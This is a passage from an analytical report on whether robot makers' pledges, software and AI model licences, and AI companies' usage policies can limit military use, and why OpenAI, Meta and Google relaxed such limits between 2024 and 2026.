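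The robots practised collecting supplies, a job that exposes soldiers to drones whenever they leave cover, and did not fight. They were not especially good at the job. Each could carry about 20 kg, and neither was waterproof or had enough battery life for field use. The tests also showed that the robots needed stronger joints and a way to get up after a fall, according to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026). The next model, announced in November, can carry 91 kg and is protected against rain and dust. Foundation plans to start making it in early 2027, although it was late paying its staff in October and does not yet know whether its research contracts will lead to large orders.

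Sacra described Foundation's defence work as maintenance and logistics and did not mention armed humanoids, but other reports from 2026 are hard to reconcile with that. eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (2026) described talks in February that covered eventually arming the robots. In July the company told Euronews that humanoids might become weapons by 2027 (*When could humanoid robots go to war?*, 2026). By November it was still concentrating on logistics but would not rule out armed versions if the US military asked for them.

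The one limit Foundation accepts is that a human must make the final decision to use force. Clearpath set almost the same limit in 2014. A Phantom that fires a rifle on a soldier's command would meet that limit, but it is the kind of machine the 2022 signatories renounced.

Even this limit is less firm than it sounds. Ukrainska Pravda's *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* (2026), a summary of a Time magazine report, describes it as an existing Pentagon procedure that Foundation says it will follow. But the Pentagon's directive allows autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them. If Foundation means that a person will confirm every attack, it has promised more than the Pentagon requires. If it means only that it will comply with Pentagon policy, those officials could approve an exception to the limit.

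Humanoids also weaken the safeguard that Boston Dynamics had been exploring, a robot that detects when someone has armed it. Foundation advertises that a humanoid can use the weapons soldiers already carry, so nobody would need to attach a weapon to it. The safeguard would have to recognise what the robot was holding and stop it from firing, which requires judgement as much as sensors. The weapons clause in the Spot terms would still apply, because it concerns use rather than attachment.

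### The import ban of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission stopped authorising new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids and robot dogs (FCC, 2026). Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The commission acted on a finding by national security agencies that had little to do with guns. The agencies argued that dependence on foreign suppliers was a risk in itself, and that hostile actors could take control of the robots remotely or use them to spy on Americans.

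Under the ban, shops can still sell models that the FCC has already authorised, and owners can keep using theirs. The ban doesn't affect purchases by the federal government, so the Pentagon can still buy a new Unitree robot. The Pentagon can also exempt particular products by finding that they pose no unacceptable risk.

The rule on foreign robots applies according to where a company builds a robot, whether or not the company has promised to keep weapons off it. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains that anything short of a "domestic end product" under federal purchasing rules counts as foreign. The rule does not cover fixed factory arms, but it probably covers mobile warehouse robots. New robots that ANYbotics builds in Switzerland or Clearpath builds in Canada are therefore likely to need an exemption, just as Unitree's do, while Foundation can sell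 armed humanoids in the United States if it builds enough of each robot there. The rule thus shelters an American firm that wants military work from some competitors that have renounced weapons, although that was not its purpose.

An analyst quoted by Chan expected the ban to protect American developers from price competition without much slowing China's industry, which has a large domestic base and other export markets. If that is right, cheap robots will remain easy to get in most of the world, including the places where armies are most likely to improvise with them.

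This policy also conflicts with the makers' best means of enforcement. Boston Dynamics' strongest remedy is to disable a robot remotely. Security agencies regard that kind of remote control as a threat when a foreign company has it, and in its June 2026 memorandum the White House took a similar view of American companies whose AI systems the armed forces depend on. A more reliable off switch makes a maker's pledge easier to enforce, but it also makes the product harder to sell to governments.

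### Turning the promise into law

A criminal law can apply to people who never agreed to a robot maker's terms, and Boston Dynamics has spent several years trying to get one passed in Massachusetts, its home state. The Boston Globe's *Mass. bill proposed to ban sales and operation of weaponized robots* (2023) reported the first attempt, which would have been the first such state law in the country. The bill passed one committee in July 2024 and lapsed at the end of that year. Boston Dynamics' page on the proposal lists the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and two industry associations among the supporters. The bill also restricts how police may use robots, so civil liberties groups and robot makers had different reasons to support it.

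The current version is the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026). The bill would make it a crime to knowingly make, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate a robot or drone "equipped or mounted with a weapon". A first offender would serve at least 18 months, and a fourth conviction could bring 15 years. Using any robot to threaten to commit a crime, criminally harass someone or physically restrain a person would be a separate offence. Victims could sue for damages and recover their lawyers' fees.

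The bill would close several gaps in the contracts. Second-hand owners would be covered by the same offence as first owners, as would companies that sold robots with weapons already fitted. The Robot Report quoted a supporter of the bill who had seen people selling robots with flamethrowers. A robot maker's terms could not prevent such sales once somebody else owned the machines. The state attorney general could grant waivers for entertainment, which MSCHF might have sought, and for research into preventing unauthorised weapons, which Boston Dynamics had found very difficult.

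But the bill keeps the earlier exemptions for the military and its contractors. A contractor in Boston could arm a Spot for the US Army without committing this crime, and only the terms of sale would forbid it. Police could use armed robots against explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They would need a warrant wherever a human officer would need one, and would have to report each use.

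The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 in May 2026. *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), a July analysis by the law firm Mintz, gave the bill a realistic chance but said it would probably have to pass before formal sessions ended on 31 July. The bill seems to have missed that date. At the end of August, LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) showed no action since the Senate sent the bill to its Ways and Means Committee on 21 May.

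California came closer to enacting a similar bill. Both chambers passed it unanimously in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it restricted useful police work too much. Hardly any legislator in either state seems to want civilians to own armed robots, and the disagreement is over what the police may do. Neither proposal got far enough to test what would happen if a state tried to restrict the military.

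### Resale, price or weak terms?

Weak terms alone explain little about why robots have been armed. Spot's terms are detailed and carry real penalties, yet MSCHF put a paintball gun on a Spot, and videos from the following year showed other unauthorised modifications. The terms may have helped a little, since the best-known armed Spot fired paint and the best-known armed Unitree robot fired bullets. However, two videos are a poor basis for comparison. Both come from people who wanted an audience, and the evidence would not include anyone who armed a robot quietly.

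Resale could undermine the pledges, but neither of these cases clearly depended on it. Boston Dynamics knew about MSCHF's project in advance, and nobody has publicly established how Atamanov got his robot.

Price probably explains more, at least for private owners. A company that sells a $74,500 machine earns enough per sale to talk to each customer, and the customer has a lot to lose if the maker disables it. Neither is true of a robot cheap enough to order casually. A maker could lease its cheaper robots instead of selling them, but it would have to track thousands of small customers, and most buyers would choose a competitor that let them own the machine.

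None of the three explanations fits armies very well. An army can afford a new Spot, so it doesn't need to buy one second-hand, and it can read the terms before it orders. If it wants a robot with a gun, it can go to Ghost Robotics, which has shown one, or to Foundation, which says it might build one. The army still loses the help of the signatories' engineers and whatever their robots do better. How much this loss matters depends on how far ahead the signatories are, and it shrinks with each new company willing to do the work.

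## Can a software licence forbid military use?

A robot maker can question a buyer before shipping a machine, but a developer who publishes software or an AI model online usually doesn't learn who downloads it. Everyone who does gets a complete copy, which the developer can't take back or switch off. The developer can still set terms in the licence, the text that sets out what people may do with their copy. Some developers have tried to prevent military use by adding a sentence to it.

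### Conditions and promises

Copyright law gives the author of a program exclusive rights, chiefly to copy, modify and distribute it. A licence gives other people permission to do some of those things, and anyone who goes beyond that permission infringes the copyright. The author can then ask a court to stop them without proving that they agreed to any terms. But a licence may also contain covenants, which are promises that do not limit the permission, and a user who breaks one has only broken a contract.

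*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) is a leading American decision on the difference between a licence condition and a contractual promise. Robert Jacobsen's project gave away DecoderPro, a program for configuring the chips that control model trains. A commercial rival copied some of its files but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the record of changes that the licence required. The trial judge thought this was a breach of contract at most and refused an injunction. The Federal Circuit set that ruling aside because the licence allowed copying and modification "provided that" the user met its terms. In California contract law, those words typically create a condition that the user must meet to have permission to copy.

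A ruling from December 2010 suggests that adding "provided that the user is not an army" to a software licence would not be enough to make military use copyright infringement. The case involved the company behind the online game World of Warcraft, which forbade players to use bots, programs that play the game for them, and a man who sold bot software. As the law firm Proskauer (2011) explained, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a player who breaks the terms infringes copyright only by also doing something the law reserves to the owner, such as copying or altering the program. Running a bot did not copy or alter the game. The judges did not want software companies to be able to turn any conduct they disliked into infringement by making the licence conditional on avoiding it.

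Steering an armed drone uses software without copying it, so in California a plain ban on military use is probably just a promise, however the developer words it. A ban on modifying the program for an army, or on giving an army modified copies, is more likely to be enforceable under copyright because it concerns rights that belong to the copyright owner.

A developer who sues to enforce a ban on military use may have to explain what the ban protects. In Jacobsen v. Katzer, a case about model-train software, Katzer argued that someone who gives software away has no economic interest for copyright law to protect. The Federal Circuit disagreed, saying that free software can bring its author a reputation, a larger market share and improvements from users, and that Jacobsen's licence terms helped him get those benefits. A ban on military use mostly protects the author's conscience, so the same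 reasoning might not apply.

A ban on military use is hard to enforce under contract law. The developer has to show that the user accepted the terms, and usually that the breach caused a loss, which is difficult if the software was free. Someone who got the software from a third party may never have accepted the terms. If the user is a US agency, the limits on suing the federal government are a further obstacle.

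### Why open-source licences let armies in

Many developers could not forbid military use in their licences without giving up the label "open source". *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), which the Open Source Initiative maintains, requires that a licence not discriminate against any person or group (criterion 5), so it cannot exclude armies. It also bars restrictions on using the program "in a specific field of endeavor" (criterion 6), such as weapons work.

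The Open Source Initiative does not allow licences to restrict what software is used for, mainly because it wanted businesses to use and improve open-source programs and feared licences that would keep them out. It is just as strict about export controls, which forbid sending some software to certain countries. A licence may remind users of those laws but may not incorporate the restrictions itself. The rule also has a practical justification, since large programs contain components by hundreds of authors. If each author could exclude uses they disliked, a company would have to check every author's list before using the program.

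Open Robotics could sign the 2022 letter while its ROS software stayed free for any army to use, because the pledge bound only the organisation and did not change the software's licence. Open Robotics said the letter put into writing a policy it had followed since its founding. But if an army puts a gun on a robot that runs ROS, Open Robotics cannot sue, because the army has broken no term of the licence. Open Robotics could forbid military use in the licence for future versions, but those versions would no longer be open source, and an army could generally keep using the old ones.

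### ArduPilot and the Russian bombers

ArduPilot, a free autopilot for drones and other unmanned vehicles, also treats its code and its developers differently. According to the project's developer site, the code is licensed under version 3 of the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who passes on a modified version to supply its source code but does not restrict military use.

ArduPilot's developers put their objection to weapons in a separate code of conduct. One of them says in a forum thread, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, that they adopted it after a vote. Under the code (ArduPilot, 2018), developers pledge not to knowingly support the weaponisation of systems that use the software. If they have reason to think a vehicle may become a weapon, they should try to find out what the work is for. They may not knowingly design, test or use an armed system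 that runs ArduPilot, even when they are not representing the project. The maintainers can reject a contributor's code or ban the contributor. Their guidelines for AI assistants apply the same code of conduct to contributions made with AI tools.

ArduPilot's pledge is stricter than the robot makers' letter, which does not mention what employees do in their spare time. But the pledge covers only developers, so someone who just downloads the software has made no promise about weapons.

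In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked air bases deep inside Russia with small drones, apparently adapted from commercial models. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) reported that the ArduPilot software handled navigation and let the drones continue along their paths autonomously. Estimates of the damage differ widely. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* put it at a third of Russia's long-range bombers. According to OpenUK's *Open source drone warfare and vibe coding on the battlefield* (2025), President Zelensky reportedly suggested that the drones had destroyed as many as 40 aircraft, while the United States counted about 20 aircraft hit and 10 destroyed. Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's creators, commented under footage of the attack that he had launched the software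 from his basement 18 years earlier. He added "Crazy," but did not appear to object.

The programmers who own the copyright in ArduPilot had no claim against Ukraine for using it to bomb aircraft. If a supplier had sold the security service drones with a modified version and withheld the source code, the programmers could have sued the supplier, most likely in Ukraine. But the supplier could have complied with the licence by providing the source code and kept selling drones for the same purpose. Nobody appears to have sued. If one of the project's developers had knowingly helped with the attack, the code of conduct would have allowed the maintainers to ban that person.

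### Meta's Llama

Meta banned military use in its terms for Llama 2, part of its Llama family of open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, and run the models without Meta's involvement. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids using the model for activities that risk death or injury, including "military, warfare" and espionage. Under the accompanying licence, Meta may terminate the agreement if a user breaks a term, and the user must then delete the model. Disputes go to the California courts.

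Meta can enforce these terms only if it learns of a breach. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says the company cannot see what developers put into a downloaded model or what comes out of it. Technical safeguards don't help much, because a user can remove them by altering the weights.

Meta found out about one breach because the people responsible had published a paper. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report of 1 November, described ChatBIT, a version of Llama 2 for gathering and processing military intelligence. Six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which were under the army's Academy of Military Science, trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue and hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command decisions. Joelle Pineau of Meta called the amount of data "a drop in the ocean", and Reuters could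 not confirm how well ChatBIT worked or whether the army used it. Reuters also found a paper in which two researchers at a state aircraft maker described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air.

Meta said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. It could have sued the researchers or their institutes, and under its licence, the case would have been heard in California. ChatBIT would have been a fairly good test of the World of Warcraft ruling, because the researchers modified Llama as well as running it.

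*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, because an automated process produces them and they serve a purely functional purpose. If that is right, the distinction between conditions and promises hardly matters for AI models, because the developer has only a contract claim either way. To win such a claim, Meta would have had to prove that the researchers accepted its terms and that their misuse of a free model caused it a loss. It would then have had to enforce the judgment against a Chinese military institute, which might well have claimed immunity as part of a foreign state.

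Meta does not appear to have used copyright law to enforce its licence's ban on military use. It did use copyright law in March 2023 to request the removal of unofficial copies of the first Llama from the internet. According to Henderson and Lemley, it gave up as the copies spread and people contested its requests. As of December 2024, they knew of no model maker that had gone to court over limits of this kind.

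Within days of the Reuters report, Meta announced an exception for US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) said that Meta was making Llama available to them and named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Another partner, Scale AI, was adapting Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Some of this work was already under way, so the exception was probably not a hasty response to the news about ChatBIT.

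Such an exception is legally simple because a licensor can give particular users more permission than the public terms do. Clegg did not exclude any uses, such as autonomous weapons, from the exception. He wrote that governments were responsible for deploying AI ethically and in accordance with international law. The general ban remained in the public terms, and Meta repeated it in its 2025 policy for Llama 4.

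Meta then added Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom to its list of permitted armies in late 2024. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union, as Kaplan (2025) announced in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*. He said Meta would consult the US government about further countries. By then the ban worked much like a private export control. It no longer ruled out military use in general, only use by armies that Meta had not approved, and armies that ignored it faced no obvious penalty.

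Meta called Llama "open source", but Fortune (2024) pointed out that it clearly fell outside the Open Source Initiative's new definition for AI. The licence's ban on military use would also have broken the initiative's older rule against restricting fields of use.

### DeepSeek and "responsible AI" licences

Meta's terms are an example of what researchers call responsible AI licences, which let people use and modify a model but list forbidden uses. BLOOM, a language model from an international research project, and the image generator Stable Diffusion came with such licences. So did early models by the Chinese company DeepSeek, including V3. DeepSeek then released its R1 model under the MIT licence, an open-source licence with no limits on use, as McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) noted in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*.

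Users of V3 were still bound by its terms after the change, but they could now get a newer model from the same company without any. It was up to DeepSeek to sue anyone who broke the V3 terms, probably in China, and it does not appear to have done so. DeepSeek has no such claim against an army that runs R1, however the army uses the model. McDuff and colleagues suspect that developers switch back and forth between the two kinds of licence because nobody has standardised the clauses or tested them in court. Stable Diffusion's developer dropped its restrictions and later restored them.

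Responsible AI licences spread quickly at first. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024), an earlier paper by McDuff, Korjakow and others, found that their share rose from 1% in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024. By May 2025 it was 12.1%, against 61.5% for ordinary open-source licences. The 12.1% figure comes from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and must refer to the roughly 650,000 models there that had any licence. The number of models with use restrictions therefore nearly doubled, from 41,700 to about 79,000, while their share halved. McDuff and colleagues describe this as growing adoption. The count did grow, but if the two surveys counted in the same way, unrestricted licences grew much faster.

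Not all of these licences mention armies. McDuff and colleagues offered developers an online tool that produced a licence with 10 compulsory restrictions and let them choose from 15 more. People created 308 licences with it in 14 months, but seldom chose the clauses on warfare and on injury or death. The researchers suggest that people may have found it hard to imagine a text generator killing anyone. That is easier to imagine now that armies have begun using language models to organise attacks.

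In principle, the developer of each model could sue a user who broke its terms, in whatever court the licence named or the law allowed. Many developers are academics or small groups that would struggle to detect a breach or pay for a lawsuit abroad. Large companies haven't sued either. Henderson and Lemley give the example of nonconsensual sexual images of real people, which image generators' licences almost universally forbid. Violations are easy to find, yet no model maker had sued the users responsible. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the owners of websites that misused open models, but as a public authority rather than as a licensor.

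Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly than rely on companies' terms. A statute binds people who never accepted a licence, including those who got their copy from someone else. Statutes are less effective against military use, because a legislature may exempt its own army, as the Massachusetts robot bill does, and has little power over a foreign one. International rules could fill that gap, but RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from Singapore, found that global forums on AI governance were paying too little attention to military uses of open models.

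### Open-weight licences in 2026

Several well-known model families never had such restrictions or had already dropped them by the time of the 2025 survey. McDuff and colleagues listed the French company Mistral's models, Alibaba's Qwen, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi as open source without limits on use. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma were the most prominent American models that did restrict use.

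Meta changed course in August 2026 by releasing Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, 2026, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*). Apache 2.0 meets the Open Source Definition, so it contains no ban on military use. Amanda Brock, head of the industry group OpenUK, called the terms "markedly different from Llama", but added that Meta had released only the weights, not the training data or code (Saini, 2026, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*).

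Commercial pressure is the most likely reason for the change. Meta wanted to win developers back from Chinese open-weight models. Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay alongside the release and, according to Nolan (2026) in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, criticised American "restrictions" for benefiting foreign labs. A military ban that Meta had never enforced in court probably mattered little to it by then, while an unfamiliar licence gives companies a reason to choose another model.

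The old ban still applies to the Llama models, which Meta continues to offer. Muse Glimmer is a newer Meta model that can run on a laptop, and its licence would not forbid building a successor to ChatBIT on it.

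## Why did AI companies adopt military limits and then drop them?

OpenAI removed a ban on military use in January 2024, Meta opened Llama to the US military in November 2024, and Google removed its promise not to build weapons in February 2025. No law or court ruling forced any of these changes. The companies had written the limits themselves for different reasons, and they gave different reasons for dropping them.

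### DeepMind's condition

TIME reported in 2024 that when Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders got Google to promise never to use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. This condition was much broader than Clearpath's 2014 vow because it ruled out even unarmed military work.

The condition was hard to enforce after the sale because DeepMind now belonged to the company that had made the promise. DeepMind's leaders hoped that an independent ethics board would govern how Google used their work, but the board met only once before Google's AI principles took its place. They tried and failed to win more autonomy in 2021, and two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other AI team, Google Brain. By 2024 Google's cloud division was selling DeepMind's technology to governments and armed forces as part of its ordinary software. One DeepMind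 employee told TIME that military work "isn't really our decision any more". The condition lost its effect as DeepMind became less independent, though Google does not appear to have formally revoked it.

### Project Maven and the principles of 2018

Google's first public limits followed staff protests. The company was a partner in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the next month, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The Next Web put the number of signatures at roughly 4,000. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. It published its AI principles days later, according to the Associated Press's *Google Pledges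 Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

In the principles, Google said it would not "design or deploy" four kinds of AI application. It ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to ...", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It also ruled out technologies likely to cause "overall harm" and those whose purpose contravened international law and human rights.

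The weapons rule left a lot of room for interpretation. Software that sorts drone footage helps an army attack people, but its principal purpose is arguably to find things in pictures, and a person still decides what to do about them. So Google might have been able to keep the Maven contract under the principles it adopted in response to the protest. The rule on "overall harm" was looser still, because Google could go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

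Google also wrote that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Bergen pointed out in *Google pledges not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* that this left the cloud business free to pursue lucrative deals. The principles still led Google to drop a bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract later in 2018.

The cloud business also made the principles hard to apply. In April 2024 TIME revealed that the Israeli military was buying cloud and AI services directly from Google under Project Nimbus, Google's broader agreement with Israel. Google replied that Nimbus was for government ministries using its commercial cloud and was not aimed at military tasks "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". But several employees told TIME that, for privacy reasons, Google could see little of what government customers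 did on its systems. Even if Google designed no weapons itself, it might not know whether a customer was using its general-purpose tools to choose targets.

### Microsoft's answer to the same objections

Microsoft's employees raised similar concerns in 2018, but the company made the opposite decision. It was bidding for JEDI, the Pentagon cloud contract that Google had given up. The contract was meant to rebuild the department's computing from headquarters down to troops in the field. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed the objections with staff at a regular meeting in October. The next day Smith announced that Microsoft would continue working with the Pentagon, as it had for more than 40 years. He conceded that some employees were still uneasy, the Associated Press (2018) reported.

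In *Microsoft response*, Smith (2018) argued that the people who defend the United States should have the country's best technology. He also thought a company that left the military market would have less say in how armies used AI. "We are not going to withdraw from the future," he wrote. Employees who objected could ask to work on something else.

The point about influence has some merit, because the Pentagon is more likely to listen to a supplier than to an outside critic. But it would justify almost any contract, since refusing one always means giving up some influence. The offer of a transfer helped employees who did not want to do the work themselves, but not those who thought Microsoft should not do it at all. Microsoft made no promise like Google's, so it had nothing comparable to withdraw later.

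### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others, with "develop or use weapons" as an example, but did not mention the military. OpenAI did not announce the change. The Intercept reported it two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024).

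OpenAI first said it had rewritten the page to make it clearer and easier to read. It then added that it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA. A spokesperson said it was "not clear" whether the old ban on military use would have allowed such projects, Verdict reported. The second explanation is more convincing, because a company can make a page more readable without changing which customers it will serve. OpenAI said it was already working with DARPA, so it had probably at least planned the project under the old ban.

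OpenAI had shown little sign of enforcing that ban. In 2023 it would not tell The Intercept whether it intended to. Custom versions of ChatGPT on OpenAI's site suggested that US military personnel were already using the chatbot for paperwork.

There is a reasonable case for the change, because a ban on "military" use applies to an army payroll clerk as well as a gunner, and would forbid DARPA's work on protecting civilian software. The new rule, like Boston Dynamics' terms for Spot, prohibited a kind of use regardless of the customer. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that it might also let OpenAI support military operations so long as the work did not directly involve developing weapons, narrowly defined. She thought it would be disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command systems around it. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, objected that the new policy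 put legal compliance ahead of safety, since developing weapons and waging war are often lawful.

Later versions of OpenAI's policy were stricter for ordinary customers and more flexible for governments. *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect that October, prohibited developing, procuring or using weapons, "including conventional weapons", as well as national security or intelligence work "without our review and approval". Under *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November, OpenAI can exempt particular partners from some restrictions case by case, with national security given as an example. Meta had made a similar arrangement for Llama.

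In July 2026, OpenAI published principles for its national security work that made it clearer how far those exceptions might go. They rule out weapons that select and attack targets without appropriate human authorisation, but uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed". OpenAI, which had banned all military use until two and a half years earlier, would now consider requests to help select targets. Under the principles, people need not decide on every action, as long as they make informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the duration. This requirement for human judgement is close to the Pentagon's own standard.

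### Google removes its list

Google's four prohibitions were still on its website on 30 January 2025, according to an archived copy cited in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025). They were gone on 4 February. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced new principles in a blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*, but did not mention that the old list had been removed. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the post, according to *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (Daily Sabah, 2025).

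In place of the list, Google promised to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to assess whether the benefits of particular work "substantially outweigh potential risks". Both ideas were already in the 2018 principles, which applied the same test of benefits and risks to technologies that might cause overall harm but excluded weapons separately. Since 2025 Google has been free to apply that test to weapons too.

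The two main reasons Hassabis and Manyika gave were that AI had become a general-purpose technology, as common as mobile phones, and that democracies should lead in a global competition over it. The first reason explains little, because the 2018 principles already allowed Google to sell general-purpose tools to armies. They forbade only technologies whose principal purpose or implementation was to injure people, and such technologies are no less harmful because AI has become common.

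In an interview with Axios, *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Hassabis added that many companies now offered capable models and that "Western democratic values are under threat". He argued that Google therefore had a duty to help where it was "uniquely suited" to do so. If an army can get a similar model elsewhere, Google's refusal does little harm to national defence, which weakens the argument for a duty to help, but it also does little to prevent misuse. Hassabis's examples were defences against cyber and biological attacks. Google's old principles expressly allowed cybersecurity work for the military and would have done little to hinder biological defence.

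Hassabis told Axios that Google's values had not changed and that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons. He and Google DeepMind had signed the 2018 pledge against them, and removing the list did not cancel those signatures. The pledge is narrower than the old principles because it does not cover weapons a person controls. It also leaves open whether a company "supports" autonomous weapons by selling a general-purpose model to an army that may use it in such a weapon.

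### Elon Musk and the drone-swarm contest

Musk signed the 2015 and 2017 letters and the 2018 pledge. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported that his company SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI had entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop technology that lets a commander direct a swarm of autonomous drones by voice. The contest was to run for six months in five phases, beginning with software that turns spoken orders into digital instructions. According to The Decoder, the later phases included finding and ultimately attacking targets.

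Tangermann, in *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*, contrasted this with Musk's signatures and concluded that he was now "looking to develop killer drones". That goes a little too far. Only the 2018 pledge restricted Musk's own conduct, and it does not cover a swarm whose commander names each target, which is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. But one person can't closely supervise a large swarm, so there would be strong pressure to let the software choose targets. If the later phases allowed that, Musk would have trouble reconciling the work with his pledge. Although he signed as an individual, he could hardly argue that he has no part in what his companies build.

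Other companies with their own limits were also interested in the drone swarm contest. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* listed OpenAI among the firms in the contest. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic had submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over its two limits.

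Google also entered and got past the first round, but withdrew on 11 February. It officially cited a lack of resources, and a spokesperson said it wanted to concentrate on work where its models were most effective. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) describes records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Both accounts could be true. If the review was decisive, Google turned down a weapons project a year after deleting its rule against weapons. Musk went ahead with the same project even though he had not publicly withdrawn his pledge. A company's published policy is evidently an unreliable guide to which contracts it will accept.

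### Staff letters since 2024

Nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the laboratory's staff, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024, arguing that Google's military contracts violated its AI principles. They asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether armies and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, cut off any military users from DeepMind's technology, and set up a body to keep such users out in future. Three months later, according to TIME's sources, the company had done none of this.

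Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered the employees at a staff meeting in June. She said that the laboratory would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to follow Google's terms. Google removed the written version of that assurance eight months later. The removal weakened the employees' position, because they had been asking the company to obey its own rules and now had to persuade it to adopt new ones.

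Google employees tried again in 2026, when the company was negotiating the use of its Gemini models on the Pentagon's classified networks. In February, Google researchers petitioned Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed the limits Anthropic was defending. In April, nearly 600 employees signed an open letter against the agreement. Google accepted an "any lawful use" term anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. The letter later reached about 1,000 signatures, as Nolan reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal.

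In May some DeepMind employees turned to a trade union to try to stop the Pentagon and the Israeli military from using Google's AI. Fortune (2026) reported that 98% of the Communication Workers Union members at the laboratory who voted had backed the union's bid. Only union members voted, so the result does not show how many of DeepMind's employees agreed.

None of these efforts visibly changed a decision at Google. The ethics review before the drone contest comes closest to an exception, but it came before the petition to Dean and the April letter, and no public evidence shows that staff pressure caused it.

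OpenAI's employees may have achieved slightly more. After the company signed its own Pentagon agreement in early 2026, staff protested, at least one senior employee resigned and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Because of the boycott, it is impossible to say how much of this was due to employees. According to *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), OpenAI later held listening sessions with staff across the company while drafting its July principles. The principles still allowed some work on targeting.

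### Which explanations fit?

Current and former Google employees told Nolan that staff had lost much of their bargaining power since 2018. Layoffs and cost-cutting had made jobs less secure, and managers hoped AI could replace some engineers. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Many employees did not know about the 2026 agreement because the company never clearly told them.

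This helps explain why Google gave way to its staff in 2018 but not in 2026. It does not explain why Google wanted to drop its limits, and it doesn't fit the other companies well. Microsoft's engineers worked in much the same job market as Google's in 2018 but won no comparable concession. OpenAI's old ban is not known to have come from a staff campaign, so a loss of staff bargaining power can't easily explain its removal.

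Every company had a financial reason to sell to armies, and The Intercept noted that OpenAI's old ban appeared to rule out an extremely lucrative customer. But that incentive also existed in 2018, when Google turned down some military revenue. Meta gives Llama away, so it could profit from the military exception only indirectly. Revenue probably explains much of why companies disliked these limits, but not why three of them relaxed their rules within 13 months.

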